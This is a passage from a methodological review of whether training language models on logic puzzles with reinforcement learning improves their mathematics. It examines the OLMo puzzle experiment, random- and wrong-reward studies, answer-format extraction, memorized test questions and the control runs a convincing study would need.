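| Then plain reinforcement learning | 29.6 | 75.4 | 15.9 | 2.8 | 29.0 |
| Or reinforcement learning with the bonus | 28.5 | 76.7 | 15.4 | 3.2 | 36.0 |

The model had gained 20.2 points on AIME by the end of plain reinforcement learning, and 17.6 of those points (87 percent) came from imitation. The share was the same on OlymMATH-Easy. Reinforcement learning added the other 2.6 points on AIME, which is less than one question is worth.

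Reinforcement learning was far more effective on the puzzles than on mathematics. It raised the average over the four puzzle types from 32 to 64 percent, and the score on Bridges from 28 to 79.5 percent. A model can evidently get much better at the puzzles it practises while its chance of solving a mathematics problem on one attempt hardly changes. The copy trained with the bonus was the best of the four on hard mathematics when allowed many attempts, but at that checkpoint it averaged 57 percent on the puzzles, 7 points less than the plain copy.

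The case for reinforcement learning rests on pass@32 for the hard problems. Imitation added 7 points, plain reinforcement learning added 6 more, and the bonus added another 7. Maniparambil and colleagues describe this as raising the ceiling of what the model can solve. But 32 attempts are too few to establish that limit, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed more to catch up with their trained versions. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 to 4 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts rises from 28 to 73 percent, even though the model could already solve the problem before training. The result is a real improvement if it holds up, but it could come from eliciting abilities the model already had.

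Gains on other tests were smaller. Of 123 problems from the Harvard–MIT tournament, the model solved 57 at least once after imitation and 61 after reinforcement learning with the bonus. On OMEGA, Sun and colleagues' benchmark, pass@32 rose from 48.5 to 54.5 percent on harder instances, from 56 to 60 percent on combined skills, and from 43 to 45 percent on problems that need a new strategy. Plain reinforcement learning produced no gain on the last two, with scores of 56 and 42 percent.

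### What the starting model had already learned

The puzzle stages contained no mathematics problems, but the model had already trained on many. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers first trained a "Think" model to imitate long reasoning on about 2.3 million examples, roughly 753,000 of them from a single mathematics collection. That model scored 57.6 percent on AIME 2025. To make an assistant that answers quickly, they then trained it on short answers with the reasoning removed, and its AIME score fell to 7.2 percent. The puzzle experiment started from the resulting model, OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT.

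So imitating puzzle solutions raised the model's AIME score from 9.4 to 27.0, a little over a third of the way back to a level it had already reached. Some of the older skill had survived the switch to short answers. *Olmo 3* compares two instruction models whose answers were about equally long. The one that had been through the long-reasoning stage scored 65.9 percent on MATH, against 60.3 for the one that had not. DeepSeek's puzzle solutions may simply have got the model to write at length again. Maniparambil and colleagues say that the model kept mathematical knowledge from earlier training and that the puzzles improved its search through that knowledge. Their stronger claim, that imitating the puzzle solutions gave the model its vocabulary of reasoning steps, is doubtful because the model had already imitated hundreds of thousands of long mathematical arguments.

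Revival can't fully explain the improvement, though, because a similar imitation stage has helped models without this history. In *Warm Up Before You Train*, Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained several base models to imitate a reasoning model's long solutions to knights and knaves puzzles, including the wrong ones. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 43.8 to 54.0 percent for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, from 55.6 to 77.4 for one with 14 billion, and from 20.6 to 28.7 for a DeepSeek mathematics model. When they instead trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on s1K, a curated set of long solutions in mathematics, physics, law and other fields, it scored 53.9 percent, almost exactly the same as after the puzzles.

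When the same 3-billion-parameter model imitated short puzzle solutions instead, its MATH500 score fell by more than 30 points, to 11 percent. The short solutions came from a different teacher, so length was not the only difference, but such a large drop strongly suggests that the form of the reasoning matters a good deal, probably more than its subject.

Puzzles are still not a good substitute for mathematics problems where those are available. Reinforcement learning on just 100 mathematics problems raised that model's score by 14.0 points, compared with 10.2 from the puzzle solutions. Training on the puzzle solutions first and then on the mathematics problems raised it by 20.7 points.

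### Nine kinds of reasoning step

To find out what had changed in the OLMo model, Maniparambil and colleagues split its attempts into passages, mostly of 80 to 250 tokens, at paragraph ends and at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". A small language model then sorted the passages into nine kinds: planning, setting up notation, listing cases, hypothesising, computing, checking, backtracking, summarising, and other. It had learned the categories from 35,000 passages labelled by two DeepSeek models. The two agreed on 86 percent of passages, and the small model matched their labels fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy across all nine kinds) of 0.80. Neither figure measures agreement with human readers.

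On the hard olympiad problems, the starting model wrote fewer than three steps per attempt, and after imitation it wrote about 20. The table shows the average number of hypothesising and backtracking steps per attempt, and the average length of the longest chain, which is the longest uninterrupted run of computing, checking and setting-up steps.

| Stage | Hypothesising | Backtracking | Longest chain | pass@32 (%) |
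|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 | 16 |
| After imitation | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 | 23 |
| Then plain reinforcement learning | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 29 |
| Or reinforcement learning with the bonus | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 36 |

Plain reinforcement learning doubled the longest chain and cut hypothesising by 70 percent and backtracking by 80 percent. On the training puzzles, both behaviours fell by more than 95 percent within 20 steps while accuracy rose.

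According to the researchers, once a model can recognise the right approach to a puzzle, it gains nothing from exploring others. It gets more reward by carrying out the first approach carefully, so training strengthens that behaviour. On a hard mathematics problem, the first approach is often wrong, and a model that no longer backtracks can't recover. The bonus preserves less common approaches, so the model stays persistent but can still change course.

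Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) found a compatible result by another method in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. They sampled 256 attempts per competition problem from published models and grouped attempts with similar wording. Models trained by reinforcement learning produced fewer distinct solutions, both wrong and right, than their starting models, while imitation increased the number of distinct right solutions.

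There is therefore fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions. The scores fit less well with the further claim that losing hypothesising and backtracking hurts performance in mathematics. Plain reinforcement learning removed most of both behaviours on the hard problems, but pass@32 rose by 6 points. On AIME, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose slightly even though hypothesising fell from 0.96 to 0.19 steps per attempt. Chain length doesn't predict the score either, since the bonus shortened the chains and the score improved.

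Counting steps also doesn't measure their quality. In one worked example, the task is to find the range of an expression, which is all values strictly between −1 and 1. The imitation-trained model solves it with a short argument. After plain reinforcement learning, the model uses the same method and then adds several checks, which the paper presents as deeper execution. One check gives a value of about 1.245, which is outside the range the model derived; the correct value is about 0.995. The step still counts as checking, even though the model wrongly accepts the value as consistent with its answer.

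In a second example, the imitation-trained model gets the right answer to a trigonometry problem, 7/12, but it puts the maximum of the function at 11/8 instead of 9/8, and its conclusion doesn't follow from that wrong figure. Pass@32 counts the attempt as a success because it is based only on final answers. Wen and colleagues also required sound reasoning, so they would not have counted it.

### Habits a model needs before it can improve

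A year earlier, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why reinforcement learning works well on some models and poorly on others. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters, in the same way. Both started with low accuracy, but Qwen's rose to about 60 percent and Llama's to about 30.

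Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already tended to verify results, backtrack from dead ends, set subgoals, and work backwards from the target, while Llama did these things much less often. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if it appears in successful attempts.

Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama briefly on Countdown solutions that another model had written to display the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Solutions that displayed the habits worked equally well when their answers were wrong. Solutions padded to the same length with meaningless filler left Llama at 30 to 35 percent, so longer solutions alone did not explain the improvement. Llama also caught up after further pretraining on mathematical text selected for the four habits, but not after the same amount of mathematical text without them.

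This helps explain the imitation stage in the OLMo experiment, which supplied habits that the starting model's short answers lacked. It also fits the finding that wrong solutions to knights and knaves puzzles can be useful training material. But apart from the mathematical text, the study's priming material came from Countdown, which was also the test. The study is therefore evidence about what makes reinforcement learning work, but only weak evidence that habits carry over between kinds of task.

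The two studies found opposite effects on backtracking. In Countdown, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification in the primed Llama model and weakened subgoal setting and working backwards. In the OLMo experiment, it nearly eliminated backtracking. The tasks may explain the difference. A Countdown player seldom knows in advance which combination will work, so they have to try combinations and reject those that fail, whereas a solver who understands a grid puzzle can often deduce the next move. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) supports this explanation. It varied the number of backtracks in the solutions that models imitated before reinforcement learning and found that the best number depended on the difficulty of the task.

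Some of the lost backtracking may also have continued without appearing in the text. Late in Countdown training, Qwen was still searching, but it went straight to the next combination without writing remarks such as that a product was too high. A classifier that splits the text at words like "wait" and labels each passage would record less backtracking in such a model. Long passages could also lower the count, because a one-sentence change of approach inside 200 tokens of algebra may be labeled "computing". *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) labels single sentences instead. Its rules count "maybe we can try" as exploring but not the calculation that follows, so the measured amount of exploration depends partly on how the text is divided and labeled.

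### How solid is the gain from unusual solutions?

The bonus raised pass@32 on the hard problems from 29 to 36 percent. Of the 100 problems, both copies solved 20, only the copy with the bonus solved another 16, and only the plain copy solved another 9. By the paired test used earlier for AIME, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23 percent of the time if the bonus made no difference.

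The copy with the bonus made 32 attempts at each of the 16 problems, and 24 of those 512 attempts were right. At least eight of the problems were therefore solved only once, so a second round of sampling could produce a noticeably different list.

The choice of checkpoint may also have raised the model's mathematics score. The paper labels the headline version, from step 15, as the best on mathematics, although step 10 was better on puzzles. Picking the version that scores highest on a test exaggerates its score on that test. One table describes all its results as best-step results, which would give the plain copy the same advantage, but the paper doesn't explain how each version was chosen for the comparison.

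Plain reinforcement learning's 6-point gain is no more reliable. The model solved 23 problems before training and 29 after, and an appendix reports that 13 had a correct attempt both times. The model must therefore have gained about 16 problems and lost about 10, although the result is described as a higher ceiling. Chance would produce a split that uneven roughly a third of the time.

The improvement over the whole experiment is better supported, although the reported counts are inconsistent. Maniparambil and colleagues write that the final model newly solved 29 hard problems and lost 5, a net gain of 24, but the scores of 16 and 36 percent correspond to a gain of 20. For the training after imitation, they report 24 gained and 9 lost, a net gain of 15, but the scores correspond to 13. The graph behind these counts marks only problems whose success rate changed by more than a noise threshold,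 which might explain the mismatch, but the appendix doesn't resolve it. Another table lists no correct attempts by the starting model, although a pass@1 of 1.5 percent would be 48 correct attempts out of 3,200.

If the scores of 16 and 36 are right, the mismatch in the counts matters little. Even if the final model had lost all 16 of the problems that the starting model solved and gained 36 others, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Something in the puzzle training improved the model's performance on hard mathematics. The data are much less clear about how much of the improvement came from the bonus, or from reinforcement learning of any kind.

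### Did the model succeed by changing course?

If the bonus works by preserving the ability to recover from a bad start, recovery should be visible in the 16 problems that only the copy with the bonus solved. The researchers looked for short sequences of steps that include both hypothesising and backtracking. The copy with the bonus produced such sequences in 11 of its 512 attempts at these problems, and the plain copy produced none in its 512.

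Such a sequence appeared in 3 of the 24 correct attempts (12.5 percent) and 8 of the 488 wrong ones (1.6 percent), so recovery was more common in correct attempts. But the other 21 correct attempts had no such sequence, so this measure doesn't explain their success. Counts of individual steps differed less. The copy with the bonus hypothesised 1.51 times per attempt on these problems and 1.34 times on the ones that both copies solved, and it backtracked 0.43 and 0.38 times, respectively.

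The paper prints two of the recoveries, which differ considerably. The first problem asks for the minimum of an expression in three positive variables. The plain copy multiplies four standard inequalities to get a lower bound of 480, notes that they can't all hold with equality at once, but still answers 480. The copy with the bonus first guesses that all three variables are equal, which gives 784. It then checks whether that point can be a minimum, finds that it can't, and solves the full system of equations to get the correct value of about 482. The proposed mechanism predicts this behavior.

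In the second problem, about the angle between two lines in a tetrahedron, both copies find a cosine of −7/18, which gives an obtuse angle. The plain copy reports that angle in 14 of its 32 attempts and never gets credit, because by convention the angle between two lines is the smaller one. In its successful attempt, the copy with the bonus recalculates in other coordinates, gets the same number, and finally adopts the convention. It recovered in a sense, but the plain copy had done the mathematics just as well, and this is one of the 16 problems that the plain copy supposedly could not solve.

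A simpler explanation is that the bonus makes attempts more varied, so they are more likely to include a correct one. That would explain why pass@32 rose while pass@1 barely changed. In smaller pilot runs on two puzzles, a general reward for random word choice reached a pass@32 of 28 percent, the same as the novelty bonus, though it became unstable later in training. Sampling the plain copy at a higher temperature would show how much of the gain comes from variety alone, but the published comparison uses only one temperature.

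Showing that backtracking affects the score would require adding or removing it directly and measuring whether the score changes. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports this type of experiment on a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can switch off or amplify. Switching off a small set of these features made a model trained by reinforcement learning perform worse, and amplifying them in its base model improved performance, including on unfamiliar tasks. Nobody has yet done a similar experiment on the steps that puzzle training adds.

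The puzzle results also come from one starting model and one reinforcement learning algorithm. Changing the model would be more informative than changing the algorithm, because this model had learned long mathematical reasoning and then been trained not to show it. The OLMo developers have also published the model from before it learned such reasoning. If the same puzzle solutions improved that model's mathematics by a similar amount, it would be learning to reason at length from them, not just recovering an ability it already had.

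## Gains that the puzzles may not have caused

In the OLMo experiment, most of the gain in single-attempt mathematics scores came while the model was imitating another model's solutions, before any reinforcement learning. Other things that accompany puzzle training can also raise a mathematics score without the model learning any reasoning from puzzles. Training can change where a model writes its answer and how long it works on a problem. Researchers' choices of the untrained model's prompt and the checkpoint to report also affect the result. Even reinforcement learning with a useless reward can produce a large gain on some models.

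### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics-specialised version of Qwen, on ordinary mathematics problems, varying only the rule for giving reward. For the wrong-answer reward, they picked problems on which the model's most common answer before this training was wrong, and rewarded it for giving that answer. The gains below are in percentage points, from a starting score of 49.4 percent on MATH500.

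| What earned the reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 | – |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer inside a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip raised MATH500 scores about three-quarters as much as rewarding correct answers did. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better. The other rewards changed the AIME score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, at most a little over one question.

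The useless rewards helped the general-purpose Qwen models too, but they left most Llama and OLMo 2 models no better or made them worse. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, ran a similar comparison and report these MATH500 scores:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 32.5 |
| Correct answer | 71.0 | 38.6 |
| Random | 57.5 | 26.8 |
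| Wrong answer | 57.0 | 26.4 |
| Format only | 55.3 | 31.5 |

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards gave Qwen more than half the gain that correct rewards did, but lowered Llama's score by almost 6 points. Unlike the Qwen model, the Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions, but random rewards also gave little or no benefit to Llama models without that training.

Most puzzle studies start from Qwen models, some of which have gained 15 points or more on MATH500 after training with a reward that contained no information. A gain of 10 or 15 points after puzzle training may therefore not come from the puzzles.

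### Why a coin flip might help

A reward assigned by coin flip goes to right and wrong attempts equally often, so on average it should teach the model nothing. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's existing tendency to write code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without it. During training with useless rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90 percent or more.

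The researchers produced much of the gain without training by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, which raised the score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. But code explains only part of the gain. When the researchers withheld reward from any answer that mentioned Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still raised the MATH500 score as much as before.

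The researchers suggest that coin-flip rewards could strengthen one habit over another because of clipping, GRPO's cap on each update. Once a token's probability has risen by 20 percent, the update stops pushing it higher. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this cap at 0.024, but one at 0.85 never does, because its cap would be 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. Over many random updates, common tokens gain a little at the expense of rare ones, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. When the researchers removed clipping, the gain no longer appeared reliably, although a few runs still improved.

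Results on a toy problem support the idea that the training algorithm itself can strengthen a model's existing preferences. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave models two choices that were equally good on average. Models trained with GRPO drifted towards whichever choice the base model had preferred, while those trained with a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, did not.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and by their estimate the random part of an update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This size comparison is less convincing than the runs, because the random parts tend to cancel out over hundreds of steps while a small bias adds up.

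They propose that the strength of the starting model matters instead. If *n* of *G* attempts are right, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the right attempts by an average of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G* (before division by the standard deviation). With 16 attempts, the reduction is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are, so it is smaller for a strong model. But the same formula gives the total advantage that right attempts would have under correct rewards, so random rewards remove the whole signal, on average, at every level of strength. The formula may explain why strong models train more smoothly on noise, but not why they improve.

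Their experiments show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards. Training then became unstable and the score collapsed.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on newly generated calculations, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only when rewards were correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that useless rewards cause the model to retrieve stored answers. The section "Test questions already seen in training" examines this evidence.

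### Work from 2026, and a test on puzzles

Contamination can't explain every gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 on freshly generated arithmetic problems. It compared a checkpoint from the end of the model's general pretraining with one from slightly later, after training had begun on more selective, task-focused text. Both checkpoints learned from the same attempts with the same random rewards, so any difference in their gains must come from the starting model. When the later checkpoint had written the attempts, the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7.

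They then replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real arithmetic problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23 percent in any run. A model can therefore improve a great deal without real problems or informative rewards, although the best run is not typical. Puzzle prompts often ask for step-by-step reasoning too, so that request could explain some of the gain from puzzle training.

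Evidence on wrong rewards is more mixed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training only on labels verified to be wrong lowered accuracy and shortened the model's reasoning. Shao and colleagues had suggested that many of their wrong labels were close to the right answers, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. The effect of wrong labels may therefore depend on how close they are to the right answers.

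*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and leaves the question open. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues give more prominence to clipping and acknowledge that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in capability. Most of these researchers agree that the starting model largely determines whether useless rewards help, and this matters more for puzzle studies than which explanation is correct.

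Wu and colleagues came closest to testing this with puzzles. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the easier SynLogic puzzles with each kind of reward, then tested it on other SynLogic puzzles, on BBH, and on the part of KOR-Bench in which models must apply newly defined operations.

| Reward | SynLogic (%) | BBH (%) | New operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 | 45.2 | 27.2 |
| Correct answer | 42.6 | 62.7 | 82.4 |
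| Random | 10.2 | 32.7 | 53.6 |
| Wrong answer | 0.0 | 30.3 | 60.8 |
| Format only | 1.5 | 44.4 | 37.2 |

The model needed correct rewards to learn the puzzles, and random rewards made it worse on BBH. But on the new operations, random rewards gave almost half the gain of correct ones. The researchers found no sign that the model had already seen those questions. Their explanation is that uninformative rewards help on tasks the base model can already solve when given several attempts.

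If they are right, mathematics is the subject in which a puzzle-trained Qwen model is most likely to improve without having learned anything from the puzzles. The study reports only logic scores for the puzzle-trained models, so it doesn't show how much mathematics improves after training on puzzles with random rewards. *SPIRAL* provides some evidence against this concern, since training on games against an opponent that moved at random did not improve its model's benchmark scores.

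### A poor prompt for the untrained model

A gain also looks larger than it is when the untrained model's score is underestimated. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were too low, and in quite a few, even the score after training was below the official or standardised score for the untrained model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Spurious Rewards* reports a starting score of 49.4 percent on MATH500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 percent.

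The prompt alone can account for a difference of that size. Shao and colleagues tried five prompts on the untrained model. Qwen's default prompt gave 49.4 percent, a bare "Math Problem:" gave 55.8, and prompts from two other research groups gave 61.6 and 63.2. A paragraph of Latin placeholder text gave the highest score, 68.8 percent, only 2 points below the model trained on coin flips. Training with three of the prompts led to similar final scores, so the gain was smaller for prompts that started with higher scores.

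In the study by He and colleagues, a better prompt and more lenient answer matching raised the untrained model's BBH score by almost as much as training on 400 puzzle types did. Even when a study uses the same prompt before and after training, the gain may come only from the model adapting to a prompt that suited it badly. To control for this, researchers can try several prompts on problems outside the test, choose the best one for each model, and then compare the models on the test.

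### An answer in the wrong place

Most benchmarks use a program to extract the final answer from the model's text. Many of these programs look for the answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. If training teaches the model to box its answers, its score rises even when the answers stay the same.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect on four published pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lyu scored their answers to multiple-choice questions outside mathematics twice, first with extractors from public code and then with one that accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82 percent of the original gain came from the format of the answers. When language models read the answers instead, the figure was 77 percent.

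On one set of school science questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with two extractors that read only the boxed answer, but 1.0 point on the same answers with another extractor that also accepts letters in the text.

The effect varies widely between models and tests. For a pair with 32 billion parameters, format accounted for only about 2 percent of the gain, because the base model already used the box when asked. On MATH500 and GSM8K, the base and trained models boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu could read, and format contributed almost nothing under the extractors that read only the box. Format therefore more likely explains gains in science and general knowledge than gains in mathematics, though it can matter in mathematics too. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with its default prompt, gave a readable answer to only 78.9 percent of MATH500 questions.

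The easiest control is to rescore both models' stored answers with a single answer extractor that tolerates differences in format, which requires no new training. Another is to train the model on the same puzzles but reward only the format. This measures more than the effect of formatting, because the format reward in *Spurious Rewards* worked largely by encouraging the model to use Python. Still, if format-only training reproduces a gain, that gain doesn't depend on solving the puzzles correctly.

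### Longer answers and larger budgets

A model that writes longer answers has more room to work through cases and catch mistakes. In *Logic-RL*, answers became about four times as long during training, so some of the mathematics gain could come from the extra length, regardless of what the model was trained on.

Length alone probably isn't enough, since Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model benefited far less from solutions padded with filler than from real reasoning of the same length.

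Training can raise a model's score by teaching it to finish its answers within the length limit. Base models sometimes repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. Lyu found that one small Qwen base model reached the 2,048-token limit in almost every answer. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores with a reward that only required an answer not to repeat any string more than ten times. A model that already reasons at length can also gain by becoming brief enough to finish.

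To exclude these effects, researchers can raise the token limit until both models finish nearly all their answers, and report how many answers still hit it. They can also give both models the same total number of tokens per problem. For example, if the trained model writes 2,000 tokens and the untrained one writes 500, the untrained model can make four attempts and submit its most common answer.

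### Habits copied from a stronger model

Many puzzle studies begin by training the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Those solutions show how to plan, check and start again, which the stronger model may have learned from mathematics. The trained model can then use these habits on mathematics problems, even though it imitated only puzzle solutions.

The best evidence comes from Shrestha and colleagues. Their model improved as much in mathematics after imitating long puzzle solutions as it did after imitating long solutions from mathematics and other fields, so the gain doesn't seem to have required anything specific to puzzles.

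As a control, studies should train a second model to imitate the same teacher's solutions to problems other than puzzles, matching the number of examples and their average length. They should also report the mathematics score both after imitation and after reinforcement learning, as *Enigmata* does.

### Mathematics among the puzzles

Some puzzle suites contain mathematics, such as the antiderivative problems that Zeng and colleagues use. Even a few such problem types among hundreds could matter, because a model can improve after training on very little mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single mathematics problem with its correct answer raised its MATH500 score by 26.0 points.

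One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, and the coin flip did almost as well, so the training probably brought out abilities the model already had. A handful of mathematical puzzle types in a suite could bring out the same abilities. A control would train one copy of the model without any puzzle type that involves algebra or more than trivial arithmetic, and another copy on those types alone. The OLMo experiment meets the first requirement fairly well, because all four of its puzzles are about placing or connecting things on a grid.

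### Picking the best checkpoint

Scores fluctuate during training, so researchers who test many checkpoints and report the one with the highest test score are selecting partly for luck. The invented model from "How generalisation of reasoning is measured" has an expected score of 30 percent on a 30-question test. If ten checkpoints all have this ability and each makes one attempt per question, the best will score about 6 points above 30 percent. With 32 attempts per question, the gap shrinks to about 1 point.

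Real differences between checkpoints or runs can mislead even more. If Chen, Li and colleagues had reported only the best checkpoint of the Llama model they trained on random rewards, they would have shown an 11-point gain, although the run ended in collapse. In one set of 16 runs by Mao and colleagues, the best run raised accuracy from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, but the average gain was 4.5 points, so the other 15 must have gained less than half a point on average.

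Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the number of training steps in advance or choosing the checkpoint using separate problems. They should also report the average of several training runs, including the ones that failed.

### Models that already reason at length

If puzzle training elicits an ability that the model already had, the gain can still be useful, especially to a developer who lacks good mathematics problems to train on, but it is not evidence that the puzzles taught the ability. If elicitation explains the gains, they should also be smaller in models that earlier training taught to reason at length, since less of their ability remains unused.

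The available tests mostly fit that prediction. In the two puzzle and game studies that tested both kinds of model, base models gained about 8 to 11 points, and models that already reasoned at length gained less than 2.

The finished models may have gained less because they had already learned the same skills elsewhere, so their smaller gains don't prove that the puzzles taught the base models nothing. Small gains also occur with other training data. Shao and colleagues found that two Qwen models that had already been through reinforcement learning barely improved with further training on mathematics, even with correct rewards.

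A gain on a model that reasons at length doesn't prove that the puzzles taught it anything either, since the Llama model improved when trained on random rewards. The strongest evidence that puzzles can teach a model comes from the stalled ProRL model, which began to improve again when Zeng and colleagues trained it on puzzles. To show that the puzzles taught it something, they would have to improve it more than random rewards or fresh mathematics problems do. The evidence would be stronger still if the model began to solve problems it had failed in hundreds of earlier attempts.

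### The control runs a convincing study needs

A study can test most of these explanations by training further copies of the same starting model and comparing their mathematics scores with that of the puzzle-trained copy:

- **Random reward.** One copy trains on the same puzzles for the same number of steps, with a coin flip in place of the verifier. If its mathematics improves as much, solving the puzzles correctly was not what helped.
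- **Format-only reward.** Another copy earns reward on the same puzzles for presenting an answer properly, whether or not the answer is right.
- **Equal-length data without puzzles.** If the study has an imitation stage, one copy imitates the same teacher's solutions to other problems, matched in number and length. It then has the same reinforcement learning as the puzzle-trained copy.
- **Equal compute on mathematics.** One copy trains on mathematics problems that it hasn't seen before, with the same amount of computation, counting the tokens it generates as well as the training steps.
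- **Several model families.** The researchers repeat all these runs on at least one model outside the Qwen family and on one that already reasons at length, with several random seeds for each.

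## Test questions already seen in training

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. It can inflate the measured gain from puzzle training even if the model has memorized the same material before and after. A model doesn't recall everything it has memorized on every attempt, and further training can make recall more reliable, which raises the score without improving the model's reasoning.

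Suppose a model can work out 30 of a test's 100 questions and has memorized the answers to 40 others, which it recalls half the time. It scores 50 percent. If puzzle training raises the recall rate to 90 percent, the score rises to 66 percent. On a new test of equal difficulty, the model would score 30 percent both before and after the training. Pass@k doesn't separate recall from reasoning, because both memorized and reasoned answers turn up among many attempts.

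### Finishing a question from its opening words

*Spurious Rewards* had shown that useless rewards raise Qwen's mathematics scores. To test whether memorization was the reason, *Reasoning or Memorization?* cut test questions off after 80, 60 or 40 percent of their text and had models continue them. One MATH500 question asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and answered it correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors.

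The table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60 percent of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 32.0 | 3.8 |
| AMC (83 questions) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
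| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. Memorization increases with model size. On MATH500, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed 22, 32 and 44 percent of the questions. The comparison with Llama is necessary because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80 percent of each question's text, even Llama completed 13 percent of the AIME 2024 questions, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 57 percent.

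A model that can complete a question has memorized the question but not necessarily the answer, because it may reconstruct the question and then solve it. But most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 seems to come from memory. Over 16 attempts per question, it averaged 18.3 percent with the full text and 14.2 percent with only the first 40 percent of the text. From that partial text, it could reconstruct just 5 of the 30 questions exactly. At its usual success rate, it would solve about one of those five, but a score of 14.2 percent is equivalent to more than four correct answers.

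The evidence is weaker for instruction-trained models, from which several puzzle studies start. The paper contrasts Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered 53.6 percent of MATH500 questions from 60 percent of the text, with Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 2.4 percent. But this Llama model answered only 1.6 percent even with the whole question, so it could hardly have done better. The instruction-trained versions make a fairer comparison:

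| Model | Whole question (%) | First 60 percent of the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 15.0 |

The Qwen model does only somewhat better than Llama on partial questions, relative to its score on whole ones. On AIME 2024, it averaged 11.7 percent when given the whole question and 0.2 percent when given only the first 40 percent of the question. However, the model may still retain what its base version had stored, since chat training may only have discouraged it from continuing a cut-off question.

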